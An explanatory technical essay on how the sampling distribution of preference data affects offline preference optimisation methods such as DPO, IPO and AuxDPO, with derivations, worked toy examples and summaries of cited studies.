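# How the sampling distribution of preference data limits offline preference optimisation

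## Preference data, and the distributions that a training run involves

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and the software that runs it draws one response at random from that distribution. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the next step, preference optimisation, they collect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, recording which one a judge preferred, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind of response more probable.

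In *offline* preference optimisation, all the comparisons exist before this stage of training starts, and no new responses are drawn while it runs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the best-known offline method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning. DPO takes little compute, but its data are limited by the source of the responses. Often the model itself, as it stood before this stage, produced the responses that the judge compared. If that model almost never gives a certain excellent answer, the dataset will almost never contain it, and judges will rarely have had the chance to prefer it.

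### Making a preference dataset

To build a preference dataset, developers sample two or more responses to each prompt x from one or more models, and a judge picks the better response of a pair. Each entry in the dataset is a triplet of the prompt, the preferred response y_w (w for "winner") and the rejected response y_l (l for "loser").

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, split this process into a distribution of prompts, a generator for each of the two responses, and a labelling process that returns a verdict with some probability. The developer chooses the prompts and both generators but cannot directly set the verdicts, which depend on who does the judging. They also point out that this is odd by the standards of ordinary machine learning. In ordinary likelihood training, the developer has samples from the distribution that the model should imitate, whereas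 preference learning provides only the outputs of competing generators and a record of which output won.

People judged the pairs in the older public datasets. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) counts 118,263 human-labelled pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and 92,858 in OpenAI's summarisation dataset. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now use another language model as the judge. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a Cantonese model, reports that its developers gathered no human preference labels because they lacked the resources.

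LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese and English models, is an example of current practice. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses to each prompt from their own SFT model and used gpt-oss-120b to score most of the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and kept the pair only if the better response scored above 6 and beat the other by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not just learn to write longer responses. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models and 144,131 for the larger.

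### Where the responses come from

The *starting model*, π_ref, is the model before preference training. The *trained model*, π_θ, begins as an exact copy of π_ref, and training changes its parameters θ. The *sampling distribution*, μ, is the distribution that the compared responses came from. The definition of a preference dataset does not require μ to equal π_ref. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that some theoretical work treats the two as the same and other work distinguishes them.

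Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting model gives A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.099 and C with probability 0.001. A is dull, B is somewhat better, and C is excellent.

If developers sample from the starting model without alteration, then μ = π_ref, and C appears about once in a thousand draws. LLM-jp-4 comes close to this case, because its SFT model both generated the responses and served as the reference for DPO, but the match is inexact for two reasons.

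First, developers rarely sample from the full distribution. The LLM-jp-4 team used a "top-p" of 0.95, so at each step the software keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens (words or pieces of words) whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. If A, B and C were single tokens, this rule would keep A and B and discard C. The CantoneseLLM team used a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more probable. Those settings would keep only A. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and an unusual response can still be sampled if none of its tokens is too improbable. Even so, both teams' settings remove probability from the responses that were already rare.

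The other reason is selection. Most of the theory assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. Pairs made from the best and worst of four draws are not independent, and they contain more extreme responses than random pairs do.

In many public datasets, μ comes from models other than the one being trained. Cui and colleagues built the UltraFeedback dataset from 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. For each prompt, they picked four models at random, collected one response from each, and had GPT-4 score all four. This made the responses varied, as intended, but a model from outside the pool that is trained on UltraFeedback learns from responses it might never have written.

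Such reuse is common. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew model whose DPO data started from a public mixture of nearly 300,000 pairs. That mixture comes from the Tulu 3 project. According to the dataset study *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the project's preference data was used to train Llama 3.1 models and contains responses from diverse open and commercial models. The same study found pairs in UltraFeedback whose preferred and rejected responses have identical scores, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

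The two responses in a pair can come from different sources. In part of the data described in *Olmo 3* (2025), every preferred response came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and every rejected response came from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. Neither was the model being trained. Other datasets combine the trained model's responses with responses from elsewhere. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes drawing five responses per prompt from the developers' own SFT checkpoint and adding the one or two responses that already came with the prompt. When scores tied, the developers favoured their own model's responses to reduce the distribution mismatch.

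The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where this mismatch mattered in practice. To teach the model to refuse unsafe requests, its developers first paired refusals written by people (preferred) with the model's own answers (rejected). The human refusals were highly improbable under the SFT model, and training towards them inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose earlier abilities. These problems did not appear when the developers used a system prompt to make the SFT model write the refusals itself. The case shows why developers consider who wrote a response as well as how good it is, but it is one team's experience with one kind of data, and human refusals may differ from the model's own in more than their probability.

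Rafailov and colleagues knew about this issue when they introduced DPO. They advise developers to sample the pairs from π_ref, but acknowledge that people will want to reuse public data. In their experiment on film reviews with positive sentiment, they generated the pairs from the model they were about to train. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human judgments on the output of a different but similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, whose responses came from a large model that they could not identify. To replace this missing starting model, they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses alone. This narrows the gap between π_ref and μ but does not close it, because the preferred responses are better, on average, than a typical draw from μ.

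Even if the data match the model perfectly at the start, they no longer do after the first update, because π_θ has changed from π_ref and the data have not. Data are *on-policy* if they come from the model in training, at or near its current state, and *off-policy* if they come from anywhere else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate this from the offline/online distinction, which concerns whether new data arrive during training. A fixed preference dataset is offline by definition, and it becomes off-policy as soon as the model changes.

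### Rewards and the target distribution

To say where training should take the model, one needs a measure of how good a response is. The usual device is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a number r(y), its reward, and assumes that the probability that y beats y′ depends only on the difference:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The prompt x is fixed, so the notation omits it. The sigmoid function σ turns a reward difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near 1. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 4, then B beats A about 73% of the time, C beats B about 95%, and C beats A about 98%.

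This is a substantial assumption, because under the model the first two of these percentages determine the third. The logarithms of the odds must add up (1 + 3 = 4). *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that real preferences can break this rule even when they rank all the responses consistently, and that using a bigger neural network does not reduce the misfit.

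Developers do not simply want the response with the highest reward every time. The rewards are estimates, reliable only near the data behind them, and a model that always gives one answer loses its variety. So the standard objective adds a penalty for departure from the starting model:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π, the model being evaluated. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from π. The divergence is zero if the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the weight of this penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, π_ref. Both averages use responses from π, and the sampling distribution μ does not appear in the formula.

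The objective has an exact solution. Divide J by β and gather everything under one average:

J(π)/β = E_{y∼π}[ log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ) ].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Then J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Since log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, J(π) is largest when π = π*. The probability of each response under π*, the *target distribution*, is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

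At β = 1, response A keeps its weight of 0.9, B's weight becomes 0.099 × e ≈ 0.269, and C's becomes 0.001 × e⁴ ≈ 0.055. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 1.224, gives the target. At β = 0.5, each multiplier is squared, so C's rises from about 55 to about 2,981.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 73.5% | 19.5% |
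| B | 1 | 9.9% | 22.0% | 15.9% |
| C | 4 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 64.6% |

At β = 0.5, a model that always answers C scores less than the target. It gets the full reward of 4, but its penalty is 0.5 × log(1000) ≈ 3.45, which leaves about 0.55, compared with about 0.76 for the target. At β = 1, the all-C model scores far lower, about −2.9.

To *correct* a model here means to move it from the starting distribution to the target, which does not necessarily make the model good. At β = 1, a fully corrected model still gives the dull answer nearly three times in four and the excellent one less than once in twenty. A training run that raised B to its target share but left C at 0.1% would have only partly corrected the model. That failure would be much more serious at β = 0.5, where C should supply almost two thirds of the answers. The LLM-jp-4 developers set β to 0.5, and Rafailov and colleagues tried values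 from 0.05 to 5 in their film-review experiment.

### From the target to the DPO loss

The obstacle to using π* directly is Z, a sum over every possible response. Z is trivial to compute with three responses but infeasible with a real language model. DPO avoids computing it through a few lines of algebra.

Start from the formula for π*, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

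Now substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ( β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β log( π*(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) ).

The probability that a judge prefers one response to another now depends only on the target and the starting model. In the example at β = 1, the logarithms for A, B and C are about −0.20, 0.80 and 3.80. All three are offset from the true rewards by the same constant, so the gaps between them exactly match the gaps between the true rewards.

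Up to this point μ has played no part. The last equation holds for every pair of responses, common or rare, whoever wrote them. The sampling distribution comes in at the next step, when the developer has to estimate π* from data. Put the trained model π_θ where the unknown π* stood, and write

r̂_θ(y) = β log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) )

for the *implicit reward*, the reward that one would infer from the trained model if it were already optimal. Then choose θ so that the recorded verdicts become as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

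L_DPO(θ) = −E_{(y_w, y_l)∼D}[ log σ( r̂_θ(y_w) − r̂_θ(y_l) ) ].

The average is over the dataset D, and that notation hides the role of μ. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, bring it into the open by writing the loss for an unlimited supply of data. With both possible verdicts spelled out, it reads:

L_DPO(θ) = −E_{y,y′∼μ}[ p(y ≻ y′) log σ(Δ) + p(y′ ≻ y) log σ(−Δ) ], where Δ = r̂_θ(y) − r̂_θ(y′).

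μ determines how much each pair counts. The objective J is an average over the model's own responses, but the loss used in its place is an average over responses from another source. Wills and colleagues accordingly describe DPO as the problem of predicting which of two responses to a prompt was preferred. A good score means good predictions on the kind of pairs that μ generates.

The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does:

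∇L_DPO = −β E_{(y_w, y_l)∼D}[ σ( r̂_θ(y_l) − r̂_θ(y_w) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w) − ∇log π_θ(y_l) ) ].

Each step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The factor in front is large when the implicit rewards rank the loser above the winner, and it shrinks towards zero as the winner's implicit reward rises further above the loser's. At the start of training, π_θ = π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same factor of one half.

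The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Wills and colleagues mention that the loss can therefore fall while both responses in a pair become less probable, provided that the probability of the rejected response falls proportionally more.

### The IPO loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues noticed a weakness in DPO that comes from the preference labels rather than the responses. If response B beats response A in every recorded comparison, the Bradley–Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward, so the trained model can always lower the DPO loss by making A less probable. No value of β prevents this. Most pairs are labelled only once, so almost every win looks certain in the data.

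Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the Bradley–Terry model and works with win probabilities themselves. It maximises the probability that the model's response beats a response from μ, minus the same KL penalty as before. The loss that achieves this on a fixed dataset is a squared error. Write

h_θ(y_w, y_l) = log( π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ).

Then, up to a constant factor,

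L_IPO(θ) = E_{(y_w, y_l)∼D}[ ( h_θ(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ].

DPO rewards widening the gap between winner and loser without limit, whereas IPO sets a target gap of 1/(2β) and penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. At β = 0.5 the target gap is 1, so each recorded win pulls the odds of the winner against the loser towards e ≈ 2.7 times their starting value. Opposite verdicts pull the odds the other way, and the model ends up between the two targets.

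IPO uses the sampling distribution μ in two ways, as the restatement in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows. The preference pairs are drawn from μ, as in DPO, and the model is also trained to produce responses that are preferred over samples from μ, so the solution depends on μ.

### Optimising against a reward model instead

The procedure that DPO set out to replace, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the same kind of dataset in two stages. In the first, developers train a separate reward model r_φ by minimising

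−E_{(y_w, y_l)∼D}[ log σ( r_φ(y_w) − r_φ(y_l) ) ].

This is the DPO loss with an explicit reward in place of the implicit one, and μ enters in the same way. The procedures differ in the second stage. The developers draw new responses from the current π_θ, score them with the reward model, update π_θ to increase the reward minus the KL penalty, and repeat, usually with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

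The second stage is expensive because it requires constant sampling and calls to the reward model, which is often itself a large language model. In return, developers get an average over the right distribution. Song and colleagues stress that the penalty, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), is an average over the trained model's own responses, so measuring it requires sampling some of them. The DPO loss was derived using this penalty, but the penalty is not measured during training.

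Rafailov and colleagues found that this shortcut did not make the results worse. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In later experiments, training on fresh samples has more often done better. But fresh samples do not necessarily make up for missing comparisons. If a reward model is fitted to pairs of A and B, its score for C is an extrapolation and may be badly wrong.

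How often C comes up does change. Suppose training has somehow raised its probability from 0.1% to 20%. In the two-stage procedure, one in five new responses is now C, and the reward model scores each one. In a fixed dataset, C remains as rare as it was when the developers drew the responses.

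## When the sampling distribution changes the solution itself

The sampling distribution μ decides how much each pair counts in the DPO loss. It does not always affect the solution. DPO arrives at the same model whatever μ is, provided that four conditions hold:

- The preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- μ gives every response some probability.
- The supply of comparisons is unlimited.
- The model can represent any distribution over responses.

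No real training run meets all four, but it helps to see why they are enough.

### Why μ drops out in the favourable case

Take a single pair of responses, y and y′, and write p for the probability that y wins. The pair's term in the DPO loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, where Δ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, so that the predicted win probability equals the true one. The pair's weight, μ(y) μ(y′), makes the term larger or smaller, but it does not move the point where the minimum lies. Solving σ(Δ) = p for the model gives a formula that *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) states as its first proposition:

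π_θ(y)/π_θ(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β).

At β = 1, multiplying the starting ratio of C to A, 1/900, by the odds that C beats A, e⁴, gives a new ratio of about 0.061. This matches the target distribution, where C has 4.5% and A has 73.5%. The calculation does not use μ.

Any one pair can be fitted in this way. Fitting all of them at once requires the gap between C and A to equal the gap between C and B plus the gap between B and A, and Bradley–Terry rewards meet this condition. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore minimise the loss on every pair simultaneously, so the relative weight of the pairs does not affect the solution. The solution is π* whether C appears in half of the comparisons or in one in a thousand.

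The other two conditions also matter. With limited data, the weights determine how precisely we can estimate each gap. If μ never produces a response, that response appears in no term of the loss, so the comparisons do not determine its probability.

A finite dataset may not have a finite solution. It does have one if a chain of recorded wins leads from every response to every other, a condition used by Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. A dataset in which some response never loses fails this condition. In CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of human preferences, 1,320 of 1,399 sets of verdicts met it.

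Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the DPO solution is the same for every full-support μ if and only if the preferences are Bradley–Terry. For the "only if" direction, suppose that one solution held for every μ. When μ puts nearly all its weight on two responses, the solution must reproduce the win probability of that pair. Since the same solution has to do this for every pair, a single set of rewards must explain all the win probabilities, which is the Bradley–Terry assumption.

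### Preferences that no single reward explains

Once preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, the useful quantity is a response's average win probability against μ:

w_μ(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[ p(y ≻ y′) ].

IPO's objective is J with w_μ in place of the reward, so the algebra that produced π* gives IPO's solution too:

π_IPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( w_μ(y)/β ).

IPO multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by a factor that depends on μ through the win probabilities. Ranking responses by w_μ gives the same order as ranking them by this factor.

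In the following example, μ decides the ranking. Response 1 narrowly beats responses 2 and 3, each with probability 0.51, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.99. Suppose developers sample from the starting model, so that μ = π_ref.

| Starting model's output | w_μ(1) | w_μ(2) | w_μ(3) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% response 3, 1% each of the others | 0.510 | 0.980 | 0.495 | Response 2 |
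| 98% response 1, 1% each of the others | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.485 | Response 1 |

The preferences are the same in both rows. Response 1 does better than response 2 by one percentage point when the opponent is response 1 or response 2, but worse by 48 points when the opponent is response 3. It therefore comes first only if response 3 makes up less than 1/49 of the samples, or about 2%.

Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether a candidate like response 2 should rank first. Many think that a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats every rival head to head, should win. The Borda count instead awards points for every rival beaten, and it can favour a candidate who wins by large margins. If a model nearly always gives response 3, switching to response 2 is a far more reliable improvement than switching to response 1. But ranking response 2 first relies on comparisons with response 3,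 which the trained model is meant to stop giving.

Chen and colleagues proved that for any fixed μ, there are preferences with a Condorcet winner that IPO does not rank first. If μ may depend on the preferences, there is always a μ for which IPO ranks the Condorcet winner first. One such μ samples the winner almost exclusively. The winner then ranks first because it scores one half against itself, while every other response scores less than one half against it.

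The paper extends this to preferences without a Condorcet winner by using the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. For any preferences, there is some μ under which every member of the group ranks above every outsider.

These results have limited practical use, because a developer who already knew which response to sample would have little need for the comparisons. Chen and colleagues leave finding a good μ to future work, but argue that the requirement is realistic because people and well-trained models produce better responses more often than a uniform sampler would. That is plausible for ordinary prompts, but it fails for a prompt like the one with A, B and C, where the starting model gives the best response least often.

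With three or more responses, there are preferences with a clear order for which IPO can rank the best response anywhere from first to second from last, depending on the sampling distribution μ. For some ordered preferences, no μ with full support makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

IPO keeps the order for every μ if preferences meet the stronger condition of *strong transitivity*, which requires that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well against every possible opponent. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, but the example with responses 1, 2 and 3 does not, since 1 beats 3 with probability 0.51 while 2 beats 3 with probability 0.99.

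It is unclear how often real preferences break the condition. Chen and colleagues constructed preferences over four responses per prompt from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. After filtering, they had 4,924 strongly transitive cases and 118 that were not transitive at all. But they calculated the win probabilities from quality scores, choosing an attribute at random for each pair, so the counts are weak evidence about how judges decide.

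### DPO has the same problem when judges disagree

DPO has no closed-form solution for general preferences, but Chen and colleagues derived the condition that its solution satisfies. For every response y,

E_{y′∼μ}[ σ( r̂(y) − r̂(y′) ) ] = w_μ(y).

DPO may mispredict individual pairs, but its predictions for each response, averaged over μ, match that response's average win probability against μ. The left side increases with r̂(y), so a response with a higher average win probability gets a higher implicit reward. DPO therefore ranks responses in the same order as IPO, and in the example above it would switch from response 1 to response 2 at the same threshold of 1/49.

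*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this agreement in the ordering and explains why it matters for ordinary datasets. Even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the pooled choices of people with different rewards generally do not. Since most datasets pool choices from many judges, disagreement between judges is enough on its own to make the solution depend on μ.

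Their example has two equally large groups of judges and three responses, A, B and C. The first group assigns them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second assigns 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward, 5, against 4.5 for A and 4 for C. DPO ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the samples, but ranks A first when C makes up 4%.

This happens because the two leading responses almost tie head to head, with the 6-and-3 response winning 49.8% of the time. Against the remaining response, it wins 57.5% of the time, while its competitor wins only 52.0%. If the remaining response appears slightly more often, that is enough to put the 6-and-3 response ahead. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes infinite data covering every response.

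This objection to DPO does not depend on average reward being the right goal. One might reject that goal because it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and because Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover it from anonymous comparisons. But however a disagreement between two groups should be settled, it is hard to see why the answer should depend on whether a third response made up 2% or 4% of the samples.

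Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and ranked the answers by average win probability. A moderate change to the sampling distribution, moving 20% of the probability from some answers to others, changed which answer ranked first. The calculation involved no language model, but it suggests that the sensitivity also occurs with real data.

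Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, which is the best average utility that any model could achieve for the users divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over user populations. They compare models within the same KL distance of the starting model. For RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their setting, the distortion can grow exponentially with how sharply users' choices follow their utilities. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, this sharpness no longer bounds the distortion. Best-against-worst pairs are not independent draws, so this result applies to them, but a worst-case bound does not measure how much harm they do in practice.

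Nash learning from human feedback avoids this dependence. It looks for a model that no rival within the allowed KL distance beats more than half the time, so the opponents are other candidate models rather than samples from μ. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion grows only in proportion to the sharpness of users' choices, no matter how developers sample the pairs.

DPO and IPO agree only on the order of the responses. Holliday and colleagues show that with complete rankings and uniform sampling, IPO implements a probabilistic version of the Borda count. DPO ranks the responses in the same order if the starting model is uniform, but unlike the probabilistic Borda rule, it violates two principles about how the outcome should change when new voters join.

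### IPO depends on μ even under Bradley–Terry

If preferences are Bradley–Terry, IPO gets the order right for every μ. The sizes of the gaps are another matter.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat DPO and IPO as members of one family of methods. Each maximises the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) minus the KL penalty, where y comes from the model, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is an increasing function. In DPO, Ψ is the inverse of the sigmoid, while in IPO, Ψ leaves the win probability unchanged (*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024).

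Under Bradley–Terry, applying the inverse sigmoid to a win probability gives r(y) − r(y′). Averaged over y′ drawn from μ, this is r(y) minus a constant, which cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so μ disappears from DPO's solution. IPO uses the win probability itself, σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which cannot be split into a term in y and a term in y′, so μ remains in its solution.

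The plain win probability also cannot exceed 1, while the inverse sigmoid has no upper limit. For A, B and C with μ = π_ref, the average win probabilities are about 0.477, 0.708 and 0.979.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward-based target at β = 0.5 | IPO at β = 0.5 | IPO at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 19.5% | 84.9% | 2.7% |
| B | 9.9% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| C | 0.1% | 64.6% | 0.3% | 67.7% |

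C overtakes A only if its probability relative to A's grows by a factor of more than 900. The reward-based target multiplies this ratio by exp(4/β), which exceeds 900 once β falls below about 0.59. IPO multiplies it by only exp(0.502/β), so β has to fall below about 0.07.

IPO and the reward-based target use different units of improvement, so there is no reason to run them at the same β. At β = 0.05, IPO gives C about the same share as the reward-based target does at β = 0.5.

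But retuning β does not restore the lost information. If C's reward were 10 instead of 4, the threshold for the reward-based target would rise from 0.59 to about 1.47. The threshold for IPO would rise only from 0.074 to 0.077, because C already beats A 98% of the time and a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the rewards, since the same ceiling protects IPO from near-certain labels, which is why IPO was introduced.

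μ also changes the gaps. Chen and colleagues proved that, with strongly transitive preferences, sampling higher-ranked responses more often can widen the gap between two responses in IPO's solution. The higher response's advantage over the lower one has to be concentrated against strong opponents: averaged over any number of top-ranked opponents, it must be at least as large as its average over all opponents.

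C and B meet this condition. If μ shifts from the starting model to almost nothing but C, the difference between their average win probabilities grows from 0.27 to 0.45. B and A do not meet it, since both lose to C nearly every time, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.23 to 0.03. Sampling excellent responses more often thus helps IPO separate the best response from the rest, but makes it worse at separating the weaker responses from each other.

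### Models that cannot represent every distribution

We now assume Bradley–Terry preferences, full coverage and unlimited data again, but drop the remaining condition. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible responses, so it cannot set each response's probability independently. Changing the parameters to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

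Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the consequences geometrically. Treat a set of rewards as a point in a space with one dimension per response. The implicit rewards that the model can produce form a surface with far fewer dimensions. If the true rewards lie on this surface, DPO finds them. If they lie off it, the estimation problem is *misspecified*, and DPO settles for the point on the surface that minimises

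Σ n(y, y′) · KL( p(y ≻ y′) ‖ σ( r̂_θ(y) − r̂_θ(y′) ) ).

The sum runs over pairs, n(y, y′) is the number of times a pair appears in the dataset, and the KL divergence compares the true probability of a win with the predicted one. DPO therefore picks the available rewards whose predictions are closest to the true win probabilities, with each pair weighted by its count, so a different mix of pairs can lead to a different model.

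The example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts from θ = 0, where each response has probability one third and the average reward is 1. Y is the best response, so θ should become negative to make Y more likely. But a negative θ also makes X less likely than Z, even though X is better than Z.

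The implicit reward of X exceeds that of Z by βθ, and the true difference is 1, so comparisons of X with Z push θ up. Comparisons of Y with X or Z push θ down. If most of the data compare X with Z, θ rises, and training makes the best response less probable.

Gopalan and colleagues computed the results for two sets of counts. The table includes AuxDPO, their proposed repair.

| Pairs in the data | Method | θ | X | Y | Z | Average reward |
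|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 X–Y, 5 Y–Z, 50 X–Z | DPO | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| 5 X–Y, 5 Y–Z, 50 X–Z | IPO | 0.10 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.969 |
| 5 X–Y, 5 Y–Z, 50 X–Z | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.199 |
| 10 of each | DPO | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10 of each | IPO | −0.10 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1.03 |
| 10 of each | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced counts, training with DPO lowers the model's average reward. The calculation uses the true win probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noisy labels nor incomplete optimisation explains the drop. Two-stage RLHF would not lower the average reward here if its separate reward model learned the three rewards correctly.

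Poor coverage does not explain the failure either. Song and colleagues argued that DPO needs a bound on how far the trained model's probabilities can exceed the starting model's. DPO fails in this example even though no probability can more than triple.

In this example, independent draws from the uniform starting model would produce the three kinds of pair equally often, and with equal counts DPO moves in the right direction. The unbalanced counts correspond to a μ that yields Y about 5% of the time and X and Z about 48% each. So this particular failure needs data from another source or a selection rule that favours some pairs, and public datasets often have both.

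### The AuxDPO repair

AuxDPO gives the loss some extra freedom, so that it can explain the comparisons without forcing the model to do so alone. It adds an auxiliary variable δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, and trains these variables together with θ. Without a restriction, the δ values could explain all the preferences and leave the model unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues therefore require that

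E_{y∼π_ref}[ δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) ] = 0.

Near the starting model, adding such a δ to the rewards does not change which parameters maximise the objective J. The auxiliary variables can absorb only the part of the rewards that could not have influenced the model's parameters.

In the example, the restriction reduces to δ(X) = δ(Y). At β = 1, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the model can represent with θ = −0.5, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ can represent. The model and δ together fit every pair exactly, so the counts no longer affect the solution, as in the favourable case. AuxDPO therefore reaches θ = −0.5 in both halves of the table.

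The repair is approximate, however, and its guarantee holds for large β, where the trained model stays close to the starting model. At β = 1, the value that reproduces the figures in the table, J is largest at θ ≈ −1, where the average reward is about 1.42. AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction, but only half as far as it should.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained instead on pairs of correct and wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions, the model scored 46.6% on held-out questions after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

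The next test measured how often three models scored the better response of a pair above the worse one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although IPO beat both in one of them. AuxDPO's extra variables and gradients require more memory. Training the 8B model with AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

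These gains do not show that unbalanced pair counts held DPO back, because the language-model experiments did not vary the counts. In a further test, Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer, or only a small set of added parameters, and AuxDPO did markedly better than DPO. This gives the misspecification account some support, because a model with less freedom to adjust its probabilities should suffer more from misspecification.

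## Why rare but highly preferred responses get little weight

In the ideal case, where the DPO solution does not depend on μ, it does not matter that C is rare. Yet a model trained on real data will usually give C too little probability. Three effects contribute to this, and they are easy to run together:

- The target distribution itself gives less probability to responses that are unlikely under the starting model.
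- A finite dataset seldom contains such responses.
- When they do appear, they supply little of the total gradient.

Only the last two reasons come from sampling. The discount in the target would remain even if a developer knew every reward exactly and could optimise perfectly.

### The discount in the target

If a response becomes ten times rarer under the starting model, its reward must rise by β log 10, or about 2.3β, to keep the same odds against the other responses in the target distribution. If the starting model had given A, B and C equal probabilities, C would have had 94% of the target probability at β = 1 instead of 4.5%.

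A better algorithm cannot remove this discount, because π* is the only distribution that maximises J, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes. A smaller β weakens the discount between responses of different quality, but not between responses of equal quality. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only separate valid outputs from invalid ones. The ideal solution is then the starting model with the invalid outputs removed and the relative probabilities of the valid outputs unchanged. A correct proof that was a thousand times as likely as another before training is therefore still a thousand times as likely afterwards.

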